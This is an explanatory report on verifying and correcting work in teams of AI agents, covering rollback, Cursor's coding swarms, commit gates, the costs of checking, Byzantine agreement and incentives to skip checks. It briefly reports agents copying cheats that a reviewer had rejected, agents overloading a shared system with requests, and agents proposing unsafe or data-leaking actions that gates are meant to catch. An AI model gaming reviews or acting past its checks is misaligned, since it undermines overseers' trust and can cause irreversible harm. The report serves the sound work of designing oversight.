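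Acting before the review finishes wastes work if the reviewer then changes the output. If the reviewer leaves an output unchanged with probability m, the expected waste is (1 − m) times the cost of the steps run before the review finishes. With m = 0.7 and steps that cost $0.30, that is $0.09. For most kinds of task m was above 0.6, but for some reviewers of tool use it was only 0.10 to 0.13, which would waste about $0.27 of the $0.30.

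A reviewer may also change only the wording of an answer, in which case the work based on it is still good. For instructions and tool use, Sherlock compares the two versions of the answer and keeps that work if the versions are similar enough. For code and mathematics, similarity measures were no better than chance at recognising equivalent answers, so Sherlock always redoes the work after a change.

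The models in these tests were small and are now old, so the exact savings may not carry over to current agents. Whatever the model, an agent working ahead must be isolated so that it cannot send an email or make a payment, because discarding its work would not undo either.

### Repairing afterwards

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's beliefs from its effects on the world. Software can always reset the beliefs by cutting the later text from the agent's context, but whether it can reverse the effects depends on the action.

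One method, the saga pattern, comes from database research in 1987. Each step has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. An agent that had booked a flight and then a hotel would cancel the hotel first. *POLAR* (2026) describes two recent versions for AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it plans the work, and STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a list of executed actions to reverse.

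Reversing one agent's action is not enough if others have already built on it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, developed a method for tracing the effects of a bad entry in an agent's memory:

1. While the agent works, the software records which memories and tool results each step used.
2. Once someone has identified a faulty memory, the software follows this record to everything that depended on it.
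3. It keeps any result that also has independent support.
4. It deletes the faulty memory, sets aside unsupported notes derived from it, and reruns only the steps that the final answer needs.

This produced the right answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which an AI judge decided what to repair. But the failure came back more often when the agent reused the repaired memory (26.6% against 12.1%). The method also doesn't find the faulty memory. Even a well-traced repair may leave some influence behind. For example, agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

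*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It also points out that a system has to record an action's consequences when the agent acts, because it cannot reconstruct them later.

### Cursor's coding swarms

The best-known case for correcting errors afterwards comes from Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool and so has an interest in showing that large groups of agents work well. In early 2026, Cursor used hundreds of agents at a time to build a web browser over about a week.

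Cursor's first design failed because agents spent too long waiting for one another. They claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock that let only one agent write at a time, and they often held the lock too long or failed to release it. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to "the effective throughput of two or three", and gives a figure of one to three in a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*. Cursor also tried sending all finished work through one "integrator" agent for quality control, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting on it.

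The team then found that requiring every commit (a saved change to the code) to be completely correct slowed the system too. A single typo could stop all work. Agents left their own tasks to fix it, and many got in one another's way. So the team let errors through for other agents to fix soon afterwards. Lin reports that the error rate stayed "small and constant" and that the system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, but gives neither the error rate nor the speed under the stricter rule, so the size of the gain is unknown.

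Code with a few errors is not ready for release, so Lin suggests keeping a separate "green" branch of working code. An agent would regularly take a snapshot of the project and quickly fix whatever was broken while the other agents kept working.

An outside assessment, Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), gave the browser's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The company sells code analysis, and it acknowledges that Cursor presented the browser as an experiment. The scores also don't separate the effect of accepting errors from the effects of Cursor's instructions and overall design, which may have mattered more. But a quick pass that gets the program working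 would not fix badly organised code.

Cursor has since become more cautious. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published in July 2026, Lin concedes that the browser "fell far short of polished software". The post also describes a run in which Cursor's old system tried to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program. The agents made 68,000 commits in two hours and produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which arise when agents change the same code in incompatible ways. The conflicts were still accelerating when the team paused the run, so the steady error rate seen on another project did not hold for this one.

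A redesigned system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours with the same model. Across four combinations of models, the new system passed 73% to 85% of a hidden set of tests after four hours, compared with 11% to 77% for the old one. The new system uses several kinds of reviewer, shared design documents and a neutral agent to settle conflicts. Lin suspects that the reviewers contributed a lot, but Cursor changed all of these at once.

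The new system still lets an agent break other agents' code on purpose. An agent that thinks a central piece of code should change can change it and leave a comment explaining why. Agents whose code no longer builds then read the comment and update their work. This is safe because the compiler, the program that builds the code, reports every place the change has broken, whereas a false claim on a shared board produces no automatic error.

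### When corrections arrive late

Repairing later assumes that a late correction still helps. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, shows how it could instead make a group's beliefs swing back and forth. In the simplest version of the model, e is the group's error, β is the strength of the correction and δ is its delay in rounds:

e(next round) = e(now) − β × e(δ rounds ago)

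Suppose agents have been estimating that a 100-minute job will take 110 minutes, and each correction removes 80% of the error it is based on. If corrections are immediate, the error falls from 10 minutes to 2 and then to 0.4. If each correction is based on the estimate from two rounds earlier, the error goes from 10 to 2, −6, −14 and −15.6, because the verifier keeps lowering the estimate in response to the original mistake. It then overcorrects upward, and by the eighth round the error is about +21.5 minutes.

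The swings die out only if β is below 2 × sin(π/(4δ + 2)).

| Delay in rounds | Correction must be weaker than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 |

In the full model, agents also move towards their neighbours' beliefs, which can raise these limits somewhat if messages between neighbours arrive without delay.

Itkin also asks where to place a limited number of "correctors", agents with access to verified evidence. The rule adds correctors one at a time, each where it most reduces a measure of how far random disturbances would push beliefs from the truth. This achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. In an example with three tightly connected groups of five agents, eight correctors placed this way cut the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement cut it to 2.5, and choosing the agents with the most connections cut it only to 2.9, perhaps because those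 agents are close together and influence the same neighbours. Itkin has not tried the rule with language models.

The experiments support the theory only where the researcher imposed its assumptions. In one such experiment, outside software calculated a correction of strength 0.5 for each estimate, and the prompt told agents to follow it. With a five-round delay, 58% to 100% of runs overshot the truth in both directions, depending on the model, compared with at most 4% when there was no delay.

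A more natural experiment used 400 factual questions, with an AI verifier and four fixed peers that always gave wrong answers. Itkin could not determine whether a five-round delay made errors fluctuate more, largely because agents often declined to answer. The share of correct answers was about the same with and without the delay (79% and 78% on one set of questions, 61% and 60% on the other). Late corrections can therefore destabilise a group in principle, but nobody has shown that this is common.

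An agent making a repair can avoid the problem in the model by checking the current state before it changes anything. For example, if someone has already fixed the build, a second fix based on yesterday's error report could break it again.

### Commit gates

Some actions cause damage that can't be repaired later, so the check has to come first. A commit gate is software that stands between an agent's proposed action and the system it would change. It can allow the action, block it or refer it to a person.

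Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, studied what happens when several checks use the same bad data. For example, if a manager withdraws approval for a database change but a cached copy still shows the approval, two different models that read the cache will both approve the change.

In tests on simulated tasks such as restarting jobs and changing access rights, when one model checked the same data source twice, both checks approved 74.2% of unsafe proposals. This share fell to 62.9% with a second model, to 33.3% with one model but an independent source for its second check, and to 22.9% with both changes.

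They also compared complete gates, assuming that reading the shared data costs 1 unit, reading independent data 3, an exact check by the target system 2, and asking a person 10.

| Gate | Unsafe actions, share of tasks | Completed safely without a person | Sent to a person | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 55.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Two models, shared data | 27.8% | 40.6% | 0% | 2.00 |
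| One model, independent data | 16.5% | 45.6% | 0% | 3.00 |
| Exact check, then independent data | 0.8% | 31.4% | 56.2% | 8.82 |
| Checks chosen to suit each case | 1.9% | 38.2% | 31.4% | 4.96 |

The gate in the last row chooses its checks based on visible signs such as the age of the data and the health of each source. The researchers tuned it to keep unsafe actions below 5%. The rate stayed below 5% on new tasks, but when they left one of two kinds of fault out of the tuning, it rose to 16% in one case and 26% in the other. In a separate test on financial tables, independent data did not help, because the small models were poor at judging the answers.

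Giving agents better information did not make a gate unnecessary. In 69.8% of the cases where their first proposal was unsafe, agents were still set to take an unsafe action after seeing independent data and getting one chance to reconsider.

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts. In a test with a real database, another program sometimes changed the data after the last check but before the action. In 36 such runs, every check that relied only on models let through the same 12 unsafe actions. The solution was to run the check inside the database transaction that makes the change, so that nothing can alter the data in between. When this check covered every condition, it allowed no unsafe actions in 216 runs, and 81% of the tasks were completed safely. It took milliseconds, while checking with two models took about 6 seconds, or 2.4 seconds without loading time.

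A database can run such a check only if it can express every condition. For example, it can confirm that an approval is still on record, but it cannot check whether the manager understood the request. When it can run the full check, blocking adds almost no delay, so there is little reason to fix errors later instead.

### Which actions suit repair

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its principal must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

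One paper classified 536 tools that agents use, of which 333 only read information. It put 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class and only 31 in the class that allows exact restoration. These classifications are drafts. A co-author who reviewed a sample agreed with only about half of them and usually rated the others as harder to undo.

**Code edits** usually meet all three conditions while they stay on a separate branch, because the version history holds the earlier code. They can therefore be corrected afterwards, as Cursor's approach assumes. However, restoring an old copy can erase what a colleague has added since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, merging the old text with the later changes kept those changes when the edits were in different paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed another decision. Once a company releases the code to customers, the edits no longer meet the third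 condition, because outsiders have acted on the code.

Agents need to check a post before making a payment based on it. A refund often depends on the recipient's cooperation, and even if it returns the money, it cannot reverse what happened in the meantime.

A mistaken **deletion** can be repaired if the software has confirmed a full backup that the agent can restore but not delete. Otherwise, the agent has to check the post before deleting anything.

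**Disclosures** are never reversible. Deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it, and changing a leaked password only limits the damage. Disclosures can also be hard to recognise, because an agent can leak data simply by opening a web address that contains it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded attacks against two rules for when an agent must ask permission. A rule that required permission only for changes caught 18 of 29 harmful actions. A rule that also required it for web visits after the agent had read data caught all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, the broader rule added only nine requests for permission to the existing 1,895.

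The library fix looks like a code edit, but a malicious version could leak passwords, and a leak can't be undone. An agent can therefore safely try the fix first and repair any mistake later only if the command has no access to passwords.

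## How the work of checking grows with the number of agents

A check that takes little work for one agent can take a lot of work for a group, because many agents may read the same post and each may repeat the check. The total work depends on which agents check which posts.

### Counting the checks

If each of n agents posts once and runs its own check on every other agent's post, the group runs n(n − 1) checks, because each agent checks n − 1 posts. At one minute per check, each agent in a group of 100 would spend 99 minutes checking the others' posts.

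| Arrangement | Checks, 10 agents | Checks, 100 agents | Checks, 1,000 agents | New point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reader checks every post | 90 | 9,900 | 999,000 | None, but checking crowds out other work |
| One central checker | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | The checker, whose mistakes and delays affect everyone |
| One reader checks each post and shares the verdict | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | The verdict, which may be wrong or dishonest |
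| Spot checks on a tenth of posts | 1 | 10 | 100 | The posts that nobody checks |

With 100 agents, a central checker or shared verdicts avoid about 99% of the checks. Sharing verdicts also spreads the work, since each agent checks one post however large the group is. But a verdict is itself a post that may need checking, and one agent's verdict that the library fix works may hold only for that agent's project. Spot-checking requires the fewest checks but lets most bad posts through.

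If every check is equally reliable, the extra checks in the first row don't reduce the average number of readers misled by a bad post. Suppose each check catches 80% of bad posts. If 99 readers each check a bad post, about 20 of them miss the problem on average. If one central checker checks it for all of them, there is a 20% chance that all 99 are misled, which also averages about 20. Separate checks make it less likely that everyone is misled at once, but only if the readers miss different things.

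Agents can make fewer errors by sharing the results of a few checks per post. For example, three agents could check each post independently, and the group could reject it when at least two of them do. If each check misses 20% of bad posts and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, the group misses 10.4% of bad posts and wrongly rejects 2.8% of good ones. This takes 300 checks if 100 agents post once each. If a single rejection were enough, three checkers would wrongly reject 27% of good posts, and 99 checkers would reject practically all of them.

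The count in the first row also applies only if every agent reads every post. If each of 100 agents reads only the five posts most relevant to its work, they run 500 checks in total, even without sharing verdicts.

### Why a central checker clogs

A central checker runs far fewer checks in total, but it has to run all of them itself. If each agent posts twice an hour and the checker can handle 50 posts an hour, it reaches its limit at 25 agents, and long delays begin before that.

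In the simplest queue model, posts arrive at random and the time per check varies at random. If λ posts arrive per hour and the checker can handle μ, the mean time from post to verdict is 1/(μ − λ) hours.

| Agents | Posts per hour | Share of time the checker is busy | Mean time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 40% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 40 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 24 | 48 | 96% | 30 minutes |
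| 25 | 50 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A check takes 1.2 minutes on average, so at 24 agents nearly all of the half hour is spent waiting. Random arrivals sometimes cluster, and a checker that is almost always busy has little spare time to clear the backlog.

With 30 agents, the backlog grows by 10 posts an hour. After eight hours, a new post has 80 others ahead of it and waits about an hour and a half.

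If agents wait for a verdict before continuing work, they post less and the backlog stops growing, but the team can still get at most 50 posts an hour approved. In a team of 100, each agent would average one post every two hours, a quarter of its normal rate. Cursor ran into this limit with its "integrator" agent.

Adding a second, equally fast checker to the same queue would cut the mean time at 24 agents from 30 minutes to 1.6 minutes and raise the limit to 50 agents. Checking a random half of the posts would cut the mean time to 2.3 minutes with one checker, but would leave the other half unchecked.

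Real delays may be longer than predicted, because agents built on the same language model tend to do the same thing at the same time. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work together and 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In another, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and some wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Agents that repeatedly ask a checker whether a verdict is ready could similarly overload it. A checker can reduce this risk by announcing each verdict once, where all the agents can read it.

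### Overhead in small teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much extra work teams of agents do. The current version covers 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six task sets, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. Every structure had the same tools and the same limit on total computation, so each agent in a team could use less computation than an agent working alone.

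One study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a central team, a lead agent assigns the work and reviews the results. In a debate team, peers debate until they agree. In a hybrid team, there is a lead, but members can also message each other directly.

| Structure | Turns per task | Overhead | Error amplification | Tasks solved |
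|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Peers | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Central | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

A turn is one round of reasoning and response, and the overhead is the number of extra turns compared with a single agent. These extra turns include assigning and discussing work as well as checking it, so the overhead overstates the work of checking alone.

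On average, the extra turns barely improved results, but the effect varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, central teams solved 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%, partly because the team's agents could research company filings and news separately. In a planning game based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, single agents solved 56.8% and independent teams only 17.0%. A single agent made one item in three turns. For the same item, a central team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

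Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the number of turns T grows with the number of agents n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling the number of agents in a large team multiplies the turns by about 3.3, whereas it would multiply the checks by about four if every reader checked every post. The formula predicts about 69 turns for 6 agents and 157 for 10, but these figures are extrapolated from smaller teams. It also leaves out how the team is organized, although teams of three took 11.4 turns when the agents worked independently and 26.1 when they worked as peers.

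In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams built on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Centralized teams built on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five agents. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the best team sizes may be different now.

### What the error figures mean

The study's best-known result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a central lead agent. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google Research blog post, Kim and Liu (2026) attributed the difference to the lead agent acting as a "validation bottleneck" that catches errors before they spread.

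The current version of the paper defines these figures, including the 17 for independent teams, as the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from the agents' logs. Independent teams could not have failed 17 times as often as single agents, because single agents already failed 53.4% of the tasks. The paper puts the ratio of failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table imply a ratio of about 1.2 for independent teams and 1.0 for central ones.

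The figures 17.2 and 4.4 appear unchanged in the current version, but the evidence that amplification affects performance is weaker. An earlier analysis of 180 combinations found that errors did more harm on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007, where p is the chance of seeing an effect at least this strong if there were no real effect). With 260 combinations, the effect is no longer significant (p = 0.332), and amplification by itself does not significantly predict performance (p = 0.658).

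The remaining link is that amplification seems to do more harm on tasks that a single agent already does well (p = 0.022), but it is not statistically significant after correction for testing 19 predictors. The analysis also uses a single amplification value for each structure across all six task sets, which makes it hard to separate the effect of amplification from the structures' other differences.

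Banu offers a simpler model of why review matters more as teams grow. Suppose n agents do separate parts of a job, each is equally likely to make an error, and any error that survives spoils the result. Without review, the team is at most n times as likely to fail as one agent doing one part. With a central checker that catches a fraction d of errors, the team is at most n(1 − d) times as likely to fail. For example, if three agents each have a 10% chance of making an error, the team fails 27.1% of the time without review and 14.3% of the time with a checker that catches half the errors.

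The teams in Kim and colleagues' main comparison had at most four agents, so 17.2 cannot be a ratio of this kind. Banu also warns against treating it as one.

For Banu's limit to guarantee that a team with a central checker fails no more often than one agent doing one part, n(1 − d) must be at most 1, so d must be at least 1 − 1/n. That minimum is 67% for 3 agents, 90% for 10 and 99% for 100. As a team grows, its checker must therefore become more accurate as well as faster, unless the team can tolerate some errors in the result.

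### Swarms of 10 to 80 agents

Anthropic tested larger groups by asking swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy browser game. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Agents proposed changes as pull requests.

The share of changes that agents merged into the game fell as the swarms grew, most steeply for the two oldest models. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 swarms opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 swarms opened 980, but they closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The number of pairs of agents whose changes might conflict rises from 45 with ten agents to 3,160 with 80.

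Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so by hardly working together. Anthropic measured this with a "code sharing" score, based on how much of the code in the files an agent worked on came from other agents. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent had a low score, so its changes rarely overlapped with those of other agents. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high share of merged changes with fairly high code sharing.

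When agents work in separate files, there are fewer conflicts to resolve, but somebody still has to check that the parts work together. All the swarms produced poor games, with confusing controls and a speed unsuited to human players. Giving agents set roles or appointing one as chief executive made little difference.

A swarm did better on a task whose parts did not depend on one another. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent then decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. A swarm of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Agents working alone found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, but Anthropic had told them to search only the core of each project. When only flaws in the core were counted, the two methods found about the same number per token.

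The swarm kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so the single arbiter does not seem to have slowed it down. If one agent missed a flaw, the others could continue, whereas in the game an unmerged change could block other agents' work.

### Agreeing when some agents are faulty

Some decisions require every honest agent to make the same choice, even if other agents lie. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies this through a story about generals who surround a city and must agree whether to attack. Some may be traitors, who can tell different generals different things.

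Three agents are too few to guarantee agreement if one of them lies. Suppose agent A leads the team and tells B and C whether to release a program. B receives "release" from A, but C tells B that A said "wait". B can't tell whether C is lying or A gave them different orders, because it sees the same messages in both cases. B has to obey A if A is honest, so it must always follow the order it receives from A. The same reasoning applies to C. So if A is the liar, B releases the program while C waits.

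A group needs at least 3m + 1 agents to tolerate m faulty ones. If a smaller group could do it, three agents could each simulate about a third of that group and so tolerate one faulty agent among the three, which is impossible. Settling for approximate agreement, such as acting within ten minutes of one another, does not lower the number.

With four agents and one liar, the leader sends an order to the other three, each tells the other two what it received, and all three follow the majority. This takes 3 + 6 = 9 messages. To tolerate more liars, agents also have to pass on the reports they receive from one another, and the number of messages rises steeply.

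| Faulty agents | Agents needed | Messages for one order | Messages if every agent sends one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 7 | 156 | 1,092 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,609 | 36,090 |

These counts are for Lamport and colleagues' original method with unsigned messages, and later methods need far fewer. Digital signatures remove the 3m + 1 limit because an agent can no longer misreport what another agent said. If A signs both orders, B and C can show each other their copies, see that A lied and fall back on a default such as "wait". A shared board also helps, as long as nobody tampers with it, because everyone reads the same text.

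None of these methods protects against shared errors, and a flaw that affects every copy of a model could make far more than a third of a team faulty at once.

Groups of language models may fail to agree even when none of them is trying to cause trouble. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on any number that one of them had started with. In 600 runs without saboteurs, they succeeded only 41.6% of the time. The rate fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16, mostly because groups ran out of time. Saboteurs added to groups of eight usually blocked agreement instead of steering the group to an invalid number.

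Warning agents that there might be saboteurs also made agreement less likely, although there were none. Groups of the larger model agreed 75.4% of the time when their instructions did not mention saboteurs and 59.1% of the time when they did. The study used two small models from one family, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. These low rates may not apply to stronger models, which agreed in much larger groups in the study that Öz described.

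Methods designed for language models have their own weaknesses. In some, one leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) notes that several faulty leaders in a row can cause long delays, and that a group may accept a leader's mediocre answer when a better one exists. The paper instead proposes that a group of evaluators score all the answers at once, with the scores combined in a way that works as long as most evaluators are honest. This avoids waiting for a good leader, but if every evaluator scores every answer, 10 evaluators and 100 answers require 1,000 evaluations. Another method gives more weight to agents that report high confidence. According to *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), this assumes that faulty agents report their confidence honestly.

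### Verifying what agents do together

Checking every post may still not be enough, because agents can cause harm together even when every claim they rely on is true. Suppose a company has an old backup and a new one. One agent confirms that the new backup exists, then deletes the old one to save space. Before that deletion, another agent confirms that the old backup exists. It then deletes the new one because it suspects a fault, leaving the company with no backup.

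Each agent takes two steps, a check and then a deletion, and the four steps can happen in six orders. In four of these, both agents check before either deletes anything, and the company loses both backups. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem. With 10 agents taking two steps each, there are about 2.4 quadrillion possible orders.

Formal verification can prove that no possible order of events leads to harm. One common method, model checking, uses software to explore every state the system could reach. The software doesn't have to list every order separately, but the number of combined states still grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent can be in 10 states, a team of k agents can be in up to 10^k states, or 10 billion for 10 agents.

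*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, compares the difficulty of verifying one agent with that of verifying several. For a single agent, the time needed grows polynomially with the size of the model that describes its behaviour. For k agents acting together, verification is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate descriptions. No known method for PSPACE-complete problems always runs in polynomial time.

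It can be even harder to determine whether a group of agents could force an outcome whatever the others do. If agents cannot see one another's internal state but remember everything they have observed, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every such question correctly, however long it runs. Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case for agents built on language models, though particular systems may still be simple enough to verify.

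Practice is far from these limits. One study in the survey verified single-agent plans of 5 to 30 actions. The only two studies of multi-agent verification treated the team as a single machine instead of modelling separate agents acting at the same time. One tool that monitors an agent as it works can check an action against a rule in milliseconds, but the survey found no test of it on more than one agent.

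Dantas and colleagues suggest dividing the problem with assume-guarantee contracts, which state what each agent will do as long as the other agents keep their own contracts. Software verifies each agent against its contract and checks that the contracts are compatible, without exploring every combination of the agents' states. In the backup example, the contracts could allow only one agent to delete backups and require it to keep at least one backup. The other agent could still report that the new backup looks faulty but could not delete it.

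## Who does the checking, and why agents may leave it to others

If agents share verdicts, a group needs only one check per post, but some agent still has to run it. The others get the verdict without doing the check, so each has a reason to leave the work to someone else.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of n agents can run a check but loses c by doing so. If at least one does, every agent gains b, which is more than c. If none does, no agent gains anything.

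Suppose a check on the library fix costs $1 and a reliable verdict is worth $10 to each agent. An agent that checks nets $9, while one that doesn't gets $10 if another agent checks and nothing otherwise. Each agent is therefore better off checking only if no other agent will.

If the agents can't coordinate and all reason in the same way, each will check with the same probability. Game theorists call this the symmetric equilibrium. Let q be the probability that any one agent does not check.

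1. An agent that checks gets b − c for certain.
2. An agent that doesn't check gets b unless all n − 1 others also skip the check, so it expects b × (1 − q^(n−1)).
3. These two amounts must be equal, or every agent would switch to the better choice. This gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).
4. The probability that nobody checks is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

| Agents | Chance that a given agent checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
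|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.8% |

An agent on its own would always check. As the group grows, the chance that nobody checks rises towards c/b, which is 10% here. With 100 agents, almost one post in ten goes unchecked, even though the group runs an average of 2.3 checks per post and one would be enough. If ten agents took turns, every post would get one check, and each agent would gain an average of $9.90 per post instead of $9.

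In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), Goeree, Holt and Smith found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the formula predicts. Contrary to the formula, larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

### Do AI agents behave this way?

The formula describes agents that weigh their own effort against their own gains. An agent told to check every post will do so even when nine others have already checked it, and an agent without such instructions may never consider checking. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, agents never went back to a source to test a peer's factual claim, which seems to reflect a missing habit more than a calculation that checking wasn't worth the effort.

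The equilibrium also requires agents to decide independently, which copies of one model may not do. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

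The table compares three assumptions about how agents decide. In the second and third rows, each agent has a 20% chance of checking, whatever the size of the group.

| How agents decide | Nobody checks, 2 agents | Nobody checks, 10 agents | Nobody checks, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| By weighing costs and gains, with c/b = 0.1 | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| From habit, independently | 64% | 11% | Almost 0% |
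| From habit, all alike | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If each agent checks out of habit, independently of the others, larger groups are safer, the opposite of what Diekmann's formula predicts. If all the copies decide alike, adding agents doesn't help. Real teams probably fall between the last two rows. A company can find out where its team falls by planting a harmless bad post and counting how many agents check it.

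Costs and gains matter again when agents work for different principals. On a public forum, each company pays for its own agents' checks, while every reader benefits from the verdicts. A company can save money by telling its agents to use the forum but never check anything for others. The companies then face the volunteer's dilemma even if their agents never think about cost. When all the agents work for one company, it pays for every check and gets all the benefits, so it can assign the checks itself.

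### When Bitcoin miners stopped checking

Blockchains had this problem before AI agents did. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers whose operators don't trust one another. Some of these computers, called miners, compete to add the next block of transactions, and the winner earns a reward. Miners are supposed to check that the latest block follows the rules before building on it, but they earn nothing for checking.

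Luu, Teutsch and colleagues named the verifier's dilemma, a problem for blockchain miners, in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015). A miner that checks every block falls behind in the race to add the next one, but one that skips the checks may build on an invalid block and lose its reward. The problem is worse on blockchains such as Ethereum, where transactions can run programs, because an attacker can include programs that take a long time to check. Luu and colleagues proposed limiting the computation in each block so that skipping the check saves too little time to be worth the risk.

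Bitcoin blocks are about ten minutes apart on average. A miner that spends ten seconds obtaining and checking each new block before starting on the next loses about 1.7% of its mining time. That loss is noticeable in a competitive business, and skipping the check does no harm as long as other miners produce only valid blocks.

In July 2015, a stricter Bitcoin rule about signatures took effect after miners signalled support for it in 950 of the latest 1,000 blocks. A small miner that had not updated its software produced a block that broke the rule. According to a notice on bitcoin.org, *Some Miners Generating Invalid Blocks* (2015), miners with roughly half of the network's computing power were not fully checking blocks. These miners extended the invalid chain to six blocks before it was abandoned, and a second invalid chain reached three blocks the next day. The notice put the miners' lost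 income at over $50,000.

Some of the miners that built on the invalid block had signalled support for the rule they then failed to enforce. Other miners can't tell from such a signal whether a miner checks anything. Likewise, when an agent marks a post as "verified", other agents can't tell from the mark whether that agent checked it.

One remedy, proposed by Teutsch and Reitwießner in *A Scalable Verification Solution for Blockchains* (2017), is to occasionally force an error into the results and pay a large reward to whoever finds it. Suppose a company plants errors in 2% of posts, and a check costs $1 and catches 80% of the errors. A reward above $62.50 then makes checking profitable on average, even if every other post is good.

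### Spot checks in volunteer computing

Volunteer computing projects divide a large calculation into jobs and send them to volunteers' home computers. SETI@home, for example, searched radio signals for signs of alien life this way. Some results come back wrong because of faulty hardware, and some volunteers cheat to climb the project's rankings. A project can catch most errors by sending every job to two computers and comparing the results, but this at least doubles the work.

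Luis Sarmenta showed how to do less in *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (2002). The server occasionally sends a computer a job whose answer it already knows, and bans the computer if it gets the answer wrong. Suppose a share f of the computers are unreliable, and an unreliable computer gives wrong results at a constant rate s. The chance that it passes k of these spot checks and then gives a wrong result is s × (1 − s)^k. This can never exceed about 1/(k × e), where e is about 2.718, because a computer that is often wrong will fail a check and one that is rarely wrong does little harm. The credibility of a computer that has passed k checks, meaning the chance that its next result is right, is therefore at least about

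1 − f / ((1 − f) × k × e)

When several computers agree on a result, the server combines their credibilities. If two computers each have credibility C and make independent errors, the chance that their shared result is right is C² / (C² + (1 − C)²). The table shows how many computers must agree for a result to be at least 99% likely to be right when f is 20%.

| Spot checks each computer has passed | Credibility of one computer | Computers that must agree |
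|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4 |
| 2 | 95.4% | 2 |
| 10 | 99.1% | 1 |

Suppose ten computers do 1,000 jobs between them. If none has a record, the server needs four matching results for each job, or at least 4,000 runs. If each computer first passes 10 spot checks, the server needs only one result per job, or 1,100 runs including the checks. If the computers share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

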